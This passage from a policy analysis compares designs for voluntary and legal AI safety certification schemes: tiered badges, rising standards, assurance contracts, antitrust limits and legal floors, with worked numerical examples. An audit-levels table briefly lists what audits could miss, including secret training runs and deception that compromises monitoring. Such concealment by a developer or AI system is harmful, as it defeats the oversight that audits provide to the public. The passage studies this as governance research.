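The two race models reach different conclusions about whether firms should know more about their rivals' capabilities. In most of Armstrong and colleagues' cases, knowing more makes disaster more likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay before rivals can see a firm's internal progress makes holding back harder to sustain, because the firm can build up a bigger lead before anyone reacts. The results differ because teams in the older model choose once and cannot respond, so learning that a rival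 is close only gives them a reason to take more risk. Firms in the newer model can respond to each other, which gives each a reason not to provoke the others. Developers adjust their plans all the time, so the newer model fits them better on this point, and it favors schemes that make members disclose their most capable internal models.

### When a weak standard makes things worse

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes how a lax standard can reduce safety. In its model, a general developer builds an AI system and pays for some level of safety. A specialist then adapts the system for a particular use and can add more safety. The two companies share revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. Each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds.

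If every cost and revenue parameter is 1 and the developer and specialist split the revenue equally, then without regulation the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.38, the developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist will do the work to stay in business. The developer earns slightly more than before, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.38.

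In the paper's worked example, the two companies also renegotiate their shares, and a floor of 0.49 on the specialist lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49. The drop is small, but Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get part of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist lowers safety. A floor at or above the level the companies would have reached without regulation cannot lower it. Floors on both companies work much better. Requiring 0.5 of the developer and 1 of the specialist raises final safety to 1, and both earn more than before because each can rely on the other to do its part.

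Tsoy does not find this backfiring effect in a model with several competing specialists. In that model, a minimum below what the companies already do changes nothing, a higher one raises safety, and a very high one may drive the developer out of the market. Whether a minimum backfires therefore depends on how companies bargain and compete. Laufer and colleagues also assume that nobody can opt out and that customers pay for safety, though customers hardly pay for safety against catastrophes. Their result is still a reason to avoid a scheme that certifies AI products but sets no requirements for the company that trained the underlying model.

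False assurance could affect people outside the industry in the same way. A customer who sees a certificate may stop doing their own checks, an insurer may ask fewer questions, and a legislature may move on to other issues. In the five-developer example, the lax standard leaves 90 percent of the risk in place. If these relaxed precautions increased that remaining risk by more than about 11 percent, the public would be worse off than with no scheme. The risk left by the strict standard would have to grow by 39 percent to cancel its benefit, and the risk left by the middle standard by 47 percent.

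### The case for a broad, modest scheme

Misuse is the best reason to want every developer to take part. If only one company has a filter, even a much better one, people can misuse another company's model instead, and a filter that all five companies use closes off that route. The broad standard can still be demanding about the few safeguards that are cheap and that fail if one company lacks them, such as screening requests about dangerous viruses. But a developer of open models may be unable to meet even this requirement, because its users can remove the filter. The lax standard's 10 percent figure depends on everyone's safeguards staying in place.

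Shared rules can also change what developers expect of each other. Players in the *Falling Behind* experiment matched their opponents' conduct, so a modest rule that everyone visibly follows might keep a race safer. But one defection can spread in the same way, and developers who are behind would probably break the rule first. The White House commitments of 2023 are discouraging because companies kept the easy promises but mostly gave no public evidence of keeping the ones that required new work.

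A broad scheme also gathers information from every developer, including those a strict scheme would never reach. Incident reports and test results from E might reveal a danger that A's models have not yet shown. But members that disclose little to the public would probably disclose little to a lax verifier too, because the verifier could not punish them for leaving things out.

Lawmakers can build on a modest scheme. A few companies published safety frameworks voluntarily, the signatories of the Seoul commitments then promised to do the same, and a 2025 California law required large developers to publish them. This sequence doesn't prove that the voluntary steps led to the law, but legislators did have existing frameworks to copy.

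A lax scheme can also take the place of a law. Suppose that a bill with a 30 percent chance of passing would hold all five developers to the strict standard and remove 80 percent of the risk. On average, the bill would remove 24 percent of the risk. Adding the lax scheme would improve on this only if the bill's chance of passing stayed above 20 percent. If the scheme cut that chance to 15 percent, the two together would remove about 20 percent of the risk on average, less than the bill alone. If it raised the chance to 40 percent, they would remove 38 percent. Whether a broad, modest scheme is good for safety may depend more on its effect on legislators than on what its members do.

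### The case for a narrow, strict scheme

A strict scheme with one member can show that its standard is workable. Rivals often claim that a strict requirement is unworkable, which is harder to argue once a competitor has met it and stayed in business. The member also learns how to meet the standard more cheaply. If A's tools and experience cut the cost of the strict standard from 8 to 6, B would join and the scheme would remove 48 percent of the risk. At a cost of 5, C would join as well and the scheme would remove 64 percent, twice as much as the middle standard.

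That depends on A sharing what it learns, which would mean giving up an advantage. Some costs may not fall either, because few people can evaluate frontier models and a second member would compete for the same evaluators. Leaders do not always stay in business on strict terms, and one that gives up suggests to others that the terms are unworkable. When Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, it gave every other developer an argument that such promises cannot survive competition. A standard that suits one rich company would also keep out smaller ones if it became law. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who similarly think government help in slowing AI down could mainly protect the companies already in front.

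The other advantage of a narrow scheme is that it leaves B, C, D and E visibly uncertified, so customers, insurers and lawmakers have a reason to keep checking them. The strict scheme is also less likely to do harm by displacing a law. It removes 28 percent of the risk on its own, more than the 24 percent that the bill removes on average, so the public would be safer with the scheme even if it stopped the bill from passing. If A loses customers to outsiders, however, the scheme removes only 19 percent, and it is worth having only if the bill still has more than about an 8 percent chance of passing.

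People can misread a narrow scheme too. A government that hears "the leading AI company is certified" may think the problem is under control when uncertified developers account for 65 percent of the risk. The sponsor could guard against this by publishing the names of the developers that stayed out, with an estimate of the risk they hold, alongside the name of the one that joined.

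## Tiers, rising standards and conditional entry

In the five-developer example, the sponsor has to choose among the three standards only because it must apply a single one to every developer from the start. It could instead offer several standards at once, tighten a lax one over time, make a strict promise binding only once rivals have signed, or focus on the developers with the largest risk shares.

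### Certificates in several tiers

Suppose the sponsor offers all three standards, each with its own badge, and every developer takes the strictest one it will accept. A takes the strict standard, B and C the middle one, and D and E the lax one. Together they remove 48 percent of the total risk, compared with 32 percent for the best single standard.

The badges have to differ enough in value for this to work. The strict standard costs A 3 more than the middle one, so its badge must be worth at least 3 more. If customers, insurers and courts treat the middle badge as nearly as good, A will switch to it and the reduction will fall to 34 percent. If B and C then switched to the lax badge for the same reason, the reduction would fall to 20.5 percent, less than the middle standard achieves alone. A government that offers legal protection should therefore save most of it for the top tier.

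Developers also have to choose a tier without knowing whether they will pass. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, study sellers in this position. A top-tier certifier passes only high-quality products, while a lower-tier certifier passes anything acceptable. A seller can try the top tier and, if it fails, get the lower badge one period later. Certifiers keep failures secret because sellers choose the certifier and don't want buyers to know.

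Invented numbers can illustrate their model. Each developer has a 40 percent chance of meeting the top standard. The top badge is worth 100, and a lower badge is worth 40 if customers know its holder failed the top test. Money received next year is worth 90 percent as much as money received now.

- If every developer goes straight for the lower badge, customers can't tell the good ones from the rest and the badge is worth the average, 64.
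- A developer that tries the top test first gets 100 if it passes. If it fails, it gets the lower badge a year late, worth about 58. It averages about 75, so everyone tries the top test.
- Customers then work out that anyone with a lower badge has failed. The badge drops to 40, and each developer averages only about 62.

If the law made certifiers publish failures, a developer that tried the top test could not hide a bad result. Trying would yield 62 on average, compared with 64 for the lower badge, so nobody would try. Developers would be slightly better off, but customers would know less and the top tier would be empty. Farhi and colleagues find that publishing failures never hurts sellers as a group but can leave buyers worse informed. Publishing failures can also reduce how much sellers invest in quality beforehand.

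That complicates the earlier case for publishing every failed application, which assumed that tests make mistakes, whereas tests in this model never do. A single verifier that grades all applicants on one scale would avoid most of the problem. A developer that missed the top standard would get the lower badge at once, for an average of 64, and customers would know which standard each developer had met. Finer grading costs more, though, and developers in the example would gain nothing from paying for it. Buyers who accept only the best could create demand for it. Farhi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the fine grades in bond ratings, which became more useful in the 1970s when financial regulators began to rely on them. A defense ministry that bought only from the top tier might create similar demand in AI certification.

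The most developed proposal for tiers in AI is in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which describes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain, and its dates for the top two levels depend on large investments being made soon. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026, as Fortune reported.

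| Level | What the auditor gets | Cost | What it could miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks or months of testing one system from outside | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between paperwork and practice, undisclosed systems | Now |
| 2: moderate | Months of deeper testing, internal documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment, secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
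| 3: high | Years of access, with authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks down to the hardware, and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the front.

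Developers may resist the higher levels to protect their secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a way to ease that worry. AVERI reported in August 2026 that it had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, which kept both the model's weights and the test questions confidential. The test covered one model and one set of safety prompts, far less than the company-wide access that level 3 requires.

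These levels measure how closely an auditor looked, not how safe the company is. A level 3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible. The company could then advertise the level without disclosing the finding, so a useful badge would have to show both.

### Standards that tighten on a schedule

A sponsor can also admit developers on easy terms and publish dates on which the standard will rise. The Montreal Protocol worked roughly this way. In 1987 it committed rich countries to freeze their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals and then halve it in stages. In 1990 governments agreed to end this use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. A two-thirds vote could tighten the limits for every member, including those that had voted against. The example is less encouraging if Downs and colleagues are right that polluters were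 ready to make most of the cuts anyway.

In the five-developer example, a schedule of rising standards does not by itself stop developers from leaving. D and E leave when the standard rises from lax to middle, and B and C leave when it becomes strict, so the scheme needs another way to keep them in.

Money already spent might keep C in the scheme as the standard rises. Suppose that compliance is a one-off expense, such as building a more secure data center. A developer that has spent 5 on the middle standard needs only 3 more to reach the strict one. C would pay 3 to keep a membership worth 5, although it would never have paid 8 at the start. With A, B and C all at the strict standard, the scheme would remove 64 percent of the risk. But C would have spent 8 in total on something worth 5, so if the schedule were published, C would foresee the loss and stay out. Hiding the plan might work once,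 but developers would then suspect that every lax scheme was a trap.

A fairer version lets gains from the easy period offset later losses. Suppose instead that costs and benefits recur every year, and that the standard is lax in the first year and strict in the second. C gains 4 in the first year and loses 3 in the second, so joining for both years is worthwhile, but leaving after the first would be better still. A deposit of slightly more than 3, forfeited by any member that leaves early, would keep C in the scheme. A, B and C would all join, and the scheme would remove 8 percent of the risk in the first year and 64 percent in the second. The average of 36 percent is higher than the 32 percent removed under the middle standard.

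However, the gains from the easy period run out quickly. With a second strict year, C would lose 2 overall and refuse to join. Standards can stay stricter only if membership becomes more valuable or compliance gets cheaper, as it may when verifiers gain experience.

Members are also unlikely to vote for it. In the example, none of them gains from paying more for the same badge, and D and E would lose their places, so a scheme run by its members would probably stay lax. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that the body overseeing auditors have many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. A scheme could use a similar board to set its standard and put the schedule in the membership contract so that members can't vote to remove it.

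Fixed dates are a poor way to schedule higher standards because, as the paper warns, traditional standards take years to update while AI capabilities can change within months. A sponsor could instead tie each increase to what models can do. For example, a developer whose model could break into software on its own would have to meet extra safety requirements before continuing. This removes the guesswork about dates but gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, so the verifier has to do the testing. Anthropic's scaling policy linked safeguards to abilities in this way, and the company weakened its promise to pause when competition made the promise a disadvantage.

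Certificates would also need to expire sooner than most do. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. It recommends that certificates state the conditions they depend on, such as the model version, and be downgraded automatically when those conditions change materially.

### Promises that bind only when rivals sign

An assurance contract is a promise that takes effect only if enough other people make it too. Some crowdfunding campaigns, for example, charge backers only if the project reaches its target. An AI developer could similarly sign a strict standard now, with the obligation beginning only when the signatories accounted for, say, 80 percent of frontier AI development. Signing would place almost no burden on a developer until then, so none would have to adopt the standard alone.

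The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' race model to show what this could achieve. It covers the earlier case of five hostile teams, none of which knows any team's capability. A payoff of 1 means certain success.

| Rule | Teams bound | Chance of disaster | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | 80% | – | 0.04 |
| Binds when four sign | 4 | 23% | 0.10 | 0.36 |
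| Binds when all five sign | 5 | 0% | 0.20 | – |

If the contract takes effect only when all five teams join, a team that refuses sends everyone back to the race and its own payoff falls from 0.20 to 0.04. If four teams are enough, every team would prefer to be the one outside. Requiring all five is therefore better if it works, but a single team that prefers to race can block the contract, which returns the chance of disaster to 80 percent.

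The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a threshold of this kind. It could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialized ones that produced 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36 percent, refused in 2001. Russia, with about 17 percent, could then decide whether the treaty took effect. It ratified in 2004, after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. The threshold reassured the countries that ratified early, but it gave a reluctant country great bargaining power and did not bring in the largest emitter.

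An AI contract would also need an agreed way to measure shares of the frontier. Computing power would be easier to measure than risk, but it is only a proxy, and companies could hide some of it. Members would also need to know that their rivals had really begun to comply, which is a good reason to embed evaluators before the threshold is reached.

### The calls to pace development together

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In Axios' summary, no lab can risk slowing down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that the petition asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. It did not ask the companies to slow down immediately.

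In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He proposed that each company first admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments finally seek a global arrangement. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if companies used them for alignment research.

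Altman and Elon Musk supported the call the same day, but agreeing that everyone should slow down is a much weaker commitment than signing a contract that takes effect when everyone has signed. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A threshold that counted Chinese developers might therefore never be reached, and one that left them out would bind American companies without easing their worry about being overtaken.

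American antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. *AI Pacing Agreements*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat an agreement between competitors as illegal, whatever its motive, if its only purpose is to limit output, but weigh the benefits and harms of a restriction that is part of a legitimate joint project. A promise to slow down together could fall under the first rule, while joint safety research in which each company sets its own timetable looks much safer. Conditional entry probably increases the legal risk, because each company's promise openly depends on its rivals making the same one.

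Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September case in which private plaintiffs allege that the four companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) notes that the EU fined carmakers that had agreed not to do better than emission rules required. A safety scheme should therefore never stop a member from exceeding its standard.

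AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division suggested that existing law already leaves room for cooperation on safety, and offered to meet any lab with a concern.

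The officials are probably right about most of what a certification scheme would do. A 2014 policy statement told companies they could share technical information about cyber threats, and something similar could cover test methods and incident reports. But Mondaq notes that the statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A strict standard that requires members to hold back a model raises that question. A sponsor could use the Justice Department's existing business-review process to ask for the department's view of a specific contract before anyone signed. That would reassure members somewhat, but it wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

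### Recruiting by risk share

The EPA first invited the 600 companies that accounted for 66 percent of the releases targeted by its 33/50 program. Of those companies, 55 percent joined, compared with about 13 percent of the roughly 7,400 invited later. If the large companies that joined polluted as much on average as those that refused, the first round covered about 36 percent of the targeted releases. Joining required very little, so the figures show that recruiting the largest polluters first can work, but not that they will accept a strict standard.

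With a strict standard, the sponsor could offer each developer what it needs to join. In the five-developer example, B would need an extra 2 and would reduce total risk by 20 points, while E would need 7 and would reduce it by 6.4. Even a very reluctant large developer can be worth the expense. If A were willing to bear a cost of only 1, it would also need 7, but it would reduce total risk by 28 points.

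Governments usually have to treat companies equally, which makes tailored offers hard for them, and a developer that knows it is indispensable can hold out for more, as Russia did. A sponsor also needs a list of developers to pursue. It could use a definition from *Frontier AI Auditing* and include any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best then available. Companies would join the list automatically as they caught up. The list would miss careless developers that are further behind, and it would not help with companies that want nothing a scheme can offer. The paper gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritize selling its AI, so demands from customers would hardly affect it.

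### A legal floor with a voluntary tier above it

A law can cover the largest developers without giving them an incentive to join. Suppose the law holds A, B and C to the middle standard and the rest of the tiered scheme stays voluntary. The table shows the share of total risk removed with the original limits, and with the limits reversed so that the riskiest developers are the least willing to join.

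| Design | Original limits | Reversed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Best single voluntary standard | 32% | 16% |
| Three voluntary tiers | 48% | 25% |
| Legal floor for A, B and C, voluntary tiers above and outside it | 48% | 43% |

A legal floor adds nothing to a good voluntary scheme when the riskiest developers are willing to join, but it removes far more of the risk than any of the voluntary designs when they aren't. Since a sponsor can't easily tell which situation it faces, the floor is valuable as insurance.

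The floor also makes the strict standard cheaper to add, since a company that already meets the middle standard pays only 3 more for it. If the strict badge were worth that much extra to B and C as well, the total in the first column would rise to 66 percent. But customers might decide that the legal minimum is good enough. A would then have no reason to go further, and the total would fall to 34 percent, as it does when the middle badge is too attractive.

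Some developers say they want a mandatory minimum standard. In June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Applying the standard only to the largest developers would partly answer that criticism, since it would spare small competitors the cost.

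Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation in November, along with voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) says Amodei presents the principles as a minimum and opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law stops states from making their own rules. A weak federal law with broad preemption would make its own requirements the most that states could demand. Developers could still join a stricter voluntary scheme, but the threat of a tougher state law would no longer give them a reason to.
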